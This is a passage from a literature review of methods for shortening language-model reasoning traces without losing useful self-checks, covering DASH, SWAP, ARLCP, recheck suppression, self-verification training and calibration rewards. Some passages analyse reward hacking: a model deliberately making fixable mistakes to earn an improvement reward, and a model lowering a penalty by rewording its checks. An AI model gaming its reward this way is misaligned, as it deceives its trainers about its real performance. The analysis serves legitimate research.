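On four sets of hard mathematics problems, adding DASH to GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5%. Adding it to DR-GRPO, a variant without GRPO's adjustments for answer length and reward spread, raised it from 58.1% to 59.5%. But DR-GRPO scored higher without DASH on AIME 2025 (50.3% versus 47.5%), and accuracy with DASH was 1.7 points below the original model's on the easier MATH-500.

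With DASH, traces contained 41% fewer statements abandoning an approach than with DR-GRPO alone, but they were just as long. One reason may be that DASH has no effect when all the attempts at a question are correct, because $A_i$ is then zero. It therefore does not discourage redundant rechecks on these easy questions, where they are most common.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often a trace that had stated a wrong answer still ended with a right one. DASH often raised this rate on AIME problems. A model trained with a bonus for short correct traces was less able to recover, and it scored 58.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 61.8% for plain GRPO. On AIME 2025, the bonus made no clear difference to accuracy. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding brevity can lead a model to make fewer useful corrections.

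Rewarding correction can also encourage mistakes. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about video, considers a reward for improvement between the first answer and the last. That improvement shrinks as first answers get better, because fewer errors are left to correct. For example, if reflection corrects 30% of wrong first answers and spoils 5% of right ones, raising first-answer accuracy from 60% to 80% raises final accuracy from 69% to 82% but cuts the improvement from 9 points to 2. A model trained on improvement alone would therefore get a higher reward by making mistakes it can fix. DASH limits this risk by keeping the reward for the final answer. But when the final answer is right, DASH treats the reasoning before the first answer the same way whether that first answer was right or wrong.

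### Measuring how much each step helps

Candidate answers provide little information about the reasoning before the first one. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the value of every part of a trace. Their method, SWAP, cuts the trace into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each step, calculates $\ell_k$, the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the correct answer. The gain from step $k$ is $g_k = \ell_k - \ell_{k-1}$. In the original model's traces, only 4% of steps produced a large gain.

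SWAP penalises a correct trace only if it is longer than the median correct trace for that question. The total penalty and the share that falls on each step are

$$P = \lambda \, \frac{L - L_{\text{median}}}{L_{\text{median}}}, \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-g_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, a 6,000-token trace on a question with a median of 4,000 tokens has a total penalty of 0.5. If $\tau$ were also 1 and the trace had two steps, with gains of 0 and 1, the useless step would receive 73% of the penalty and the useful one 27%. A step also earns a bonus if it raises $\ell_k$ above every earlier level.

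A recheck that confirms a right answer barely changes $\ell_k$, so it gets a large share of the penalty. A repair raises $\ell_k$ and gets a small share. Finding an error may not raise $\ell_k$, because the model still has to work out the right answer. SWAP partly addresses this by crediting each token for later steps as well as its own. But if the model was close to the answer, went wrong and then recovered, the recovery gets no bonus unless it raises $\ell_k$ above its previous highest value.

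The SWAP method shortened the reasoning traces of a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model by 64.3%, from 9,775 tokens to 3,486, and raised its accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 5.7 points.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| Step bonus, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Same penalty on every step | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |
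| Length penalty on the whole trace, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy and much of the shortening came without any length penalty. Applying the penalty mainly to low-value steps used 25% fewer tokens than spreading it evenly, at the same accuracy. This saving is much smaller than the headline figure.

SWAP needs the correct answer during training but no judge model. Li and colleagues did not examine which steps disappeared, so the lost text could include checks, restatements or abandoned ideas.

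### Counting reflective words

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, use a much simpler signal. Their method, ARLCP, counts words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", and gives a correct answer the reward

$$r = 1 - \alpha_1 f(\text{reflective words}) - \alpha_2 f(\text{length})$$

A wrong answer scores 0. The function $f$ is the one Arora and Zanette apply to length, so it compares each answer with the other correct answers to the same question. The two weights add to 0.2. The weight on reflective words, $\alpha_1$, is 0.05 for a trace with up to 40 of them, 0.1 for one with 41 to 80, and 0.15 for one with more than 80.

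The method is therefore close to Arora and Zanette's reward with $\alpha$ at 0.2, except that part of the penalty applies to reflective words instead of tokens. These weights penalize reflection most heavily in traces that contain the most of it, which tend to come from hard problems, although the paper describes the method as allowing more reflection on complex problems.

ARLCP, which penalizes both reflective words and length during training, shortened a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses by 53.1% and raised its accuracy by 5.8 points. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 35.0% and 2.7 points. When Yu and colleagues trained the smaller model with only the length penalty, at a fixed weight of 0.05, responses shrank by 58.1% but accuracy rose by only 1.4 points. With only the penalty on reflective words, responses shrank by 29.6% and accuracy rose by 5.6 points.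 The total penalty differed between these versions, so the results don't show which kind of penalty is better for accuracy at equal strength.

The study didn't include a version trained for correctness alone, so reinforcement learning itself may account for most of the rise in accuracy. In the SWAP experiments, the same starting model gained 4.8 points without a length penalty, although on a slightly different set of benchmarks.

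ARLCP also applies the same penalty to a "wait" that leads to a correction as to one that leads to a pointless repeat, and the model can lower its penalty simply by rewording its checks. The method needs the answer key to mark final answers, but it does not evaluate the checks themselves.

### Suppressing rechecks while the model runs

Long and colleagues intervened while the model was reasoning, without changing its training. They had found that 85–95% of rechecks only confirmed an earlier result, and they wanted to skip those while keeping rethinks, in which the model changes its approach.

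Their method, experience-driven suppression, starts with a collection of old traces from the same model. GPT-5 finds the rechecks in these traces and labels each one as necessary if it corrected something and unnecessary if it didn't. This produced a pool of 10,000 examples. When the model begins a recheck on a new problem, the method then works as follows:

1. A small classifier recognises that a recheck has begun.
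2. A text search finds the 30 past examples whose mathematics looks most similar.
3. If more than 80% of those rechecks were unnecessary, the system inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking and that the model should move on.

The wording matters because after a weaker "No need to check", the model often tried to check again, sometimes in a loop. The system also ignores new rechecks for three steps after each intervention.

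The table compares this with a version that suppressed every recheck, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, all rechecks suppressed | Accuracy, selective | Tokens saved, all / selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% | 11.4% / 8.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 11.0% / 7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% | 12.7% / 8.9% |

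Suppressing every recheck lowered accuracy in all three models, so the rare rechecks that correct errors do matter. On MATH500, the distilled model's error rate rose by about a third, from 9.4% to 12.8%. With selective suppression, it rose only to 10.2%. The other two models made small gains with selective suppression, but these could easily be due to chance.

Suppressing rechecks selectively saved at most 16.8%, on Qwen3-8B's MATH500 answers. The abstract's figure of up to 20.3% comes from suppressing every recheck.

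Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, which saved 29.9% of tokens and lowered its score by 3.8 points. Long and colleagues suggest that this did more harm than selective suppression because it also removed rethinks. That is plausible, but the two studies used different problem sets, and stopping at the first answer cut more than three times as much text. When Kang and colleagues chose settings that saved only 12.0% of tokens, the score fell by 1 point. Some of the advantage of selective suppression therefore comes from cutting less.

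The method needs a judge model beforehand but no answer key when it runs. It might also make the model state wrong answers more confidently, though this is untested. The inserted sentence describes a result as sound based on similar cases rather than this one, so if the result is wrong, the trace contains a false reassurance.

*How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) tests more directly whether useful checks survive when researchers steer a model as it generates text. They collected 100 grade-school problems that a distilled 8-billion-parameter model had solved through explicit self-checking or reconsideration. With steering, the model still solved 97 of them. The problems were easy, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the model made the same check again. But studies of length penalties could run the same test with little extra work.

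### Training a model to judge its own answers

The methods so far are meant to remove useless checks. A model that is better at checking might also need fewer checks. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models only to judge their own solutions.

The model first solves a batch of problems, and a program marks the solutions against the answer key. The model then sees a question with one of its solutions and decides whether the solution is correct. It earns a reward for the right verdict and nothing for solving problems. Each batch contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so the model can't do well by approving everything.

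The table compares this with ordinary training on solving the problems, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve / to judge | Tokens, trained to solve / to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 20.2% / 21.7% | 1,604 / 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 28.5% / 29.5% | 3,273 / 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.9% / 38.4% | 4,458 / 1,152 |

On average, the largest model matched the ordinarily trained model with about a quarter of the tokens. It scored higher on MATH500 (74.7% compared with 70.9%) but lower on AIME 2025 (11.7% compared with 18.1%).

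Chen and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from mistakes by having GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and letting each model continue from there. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge recovered much more often than the original model or the version trained to solve. So a model that writes short solutions can still be good at catching errors.

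They conclude that the model learned when a check is worth making. But the models tested are ordinary language models, and the comparison is with training that teaches them to write longer answers. A model trained only on verdicts is never rewarded for a long solution, so its solutions might stay short even if its checking hadn't improved. The experiment shows that a small model can gain accuracy without long traces, but not that practice in judging would shorten the traces of a model that already writes them.

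Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's accuracy to 40.3%, but the study doesn't report how long that model's answers were afterward.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

The studies of penalty methods, experience-driven suppression and self-verification training report accuracy and length, but not stated confidence or abstention. SURE, described in the previous section, rewards both abstention and brevity, and Zeng and colleagues at least measured abstention in their work on preference training. Nyandwi and colleagues argue that future training should directly reward calibrated confidence and recovery from errors.

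Damani and colleagues had already tried the first of these. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), makes the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after each answer, and subtracts the Brier score from the reward for correctness:

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \left(q - \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\right)^2$$

If an answer is right with probability $p$, the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating a confidence of $q = p$. For an answer that is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also can't increase its reward by choosing a clearly wrong answer just to state its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues prove that this holds for their reward but not for every way of scoring confidence. A logarithmic score has no lower limit, so the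 penalty for a confident error could exceed the reward for a correct answer.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on factual questions with and without this reward, and tested each version with and without an instruction to analyse its own uncertainty.

| Reward in training | Uncertainty analysis | Tokens | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No | 92 | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 224 | 62.3% | 0.34 |
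| Correctness and confidence | No | 113 | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| Correctness and confidence | Yes | 249 | 62.1% | 0.03 |

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, and the written analysis added a little more. Without the analysis, the model used only 21 more tokens than the one trained for correctness alone, but its ECE was a quarter as high. This suggests that good calibration doesn't require a long trace. However, these responses were a few hundred tokens at most, so they are weak evidence about the effect of shortening traces of 10,000 tokens. On six datasets unlike the training questions, the ECE without the analysis was still 0.26.

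In theory, a confidence reward should also keep a length penalty from removing checks. In an earlier example, an answer was 40% likely to be right, and a 1,000-token check could reveal whether it was right but not fix it. Under a reward for correctness and brevity, the check lowered the average reward by 0.04. Adding the Brier score makes the check worth 0.24 more, because the model can replace a stated 40% with 100% or 0%. Checking then raises the average reward by 0.20.

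More generally, suppose a correct answer pays a price $\gamma$ per token and a perfectly reliable check takes $n$ tokens. Checking is then worthwhile if

$$1 - p > \gamma n$$

With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the model gains from running a 1,000-token check on any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right, even if the check never fixes anything. Real checks are less reliable, so the threshold would be lower.

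No published method appears to combine a reward for accurate confidence with a penalty on the length of reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) comes closest. Its early versions combined confidence rewards with a penalty based on the number of sentences in the response, rather than the length of the reasoning. For one set of factual questions, the limit was two sentences.

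*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) saves computation in another way, by training a small model to state its confidence accurately so that it can share work with a larger one. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward to confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as after it, but is not designed to shorten the trace.

Adding the rewards together may not be enough. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trained a model on factual accuracy and calibration together, and found that the calibration reward rose and fell with the accuracy reward. The calibration reward rose mainly because the model made more correct claims, and the model learned little about which of its claims were likely to be wrong. A length penalty would add a third influence on the same training signal.

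Wang and colleagues found a different weakness in RLCR and two similar methods. As training went on, ECE and the Brier score improved but AUROC got worse, so the models' confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The models produced only a few different confidence values for each question, so training had few to compare. Fine-tuning the models before this training to use a wider range doubled the number of values they produced and improved all three measures without lowering accuracy.
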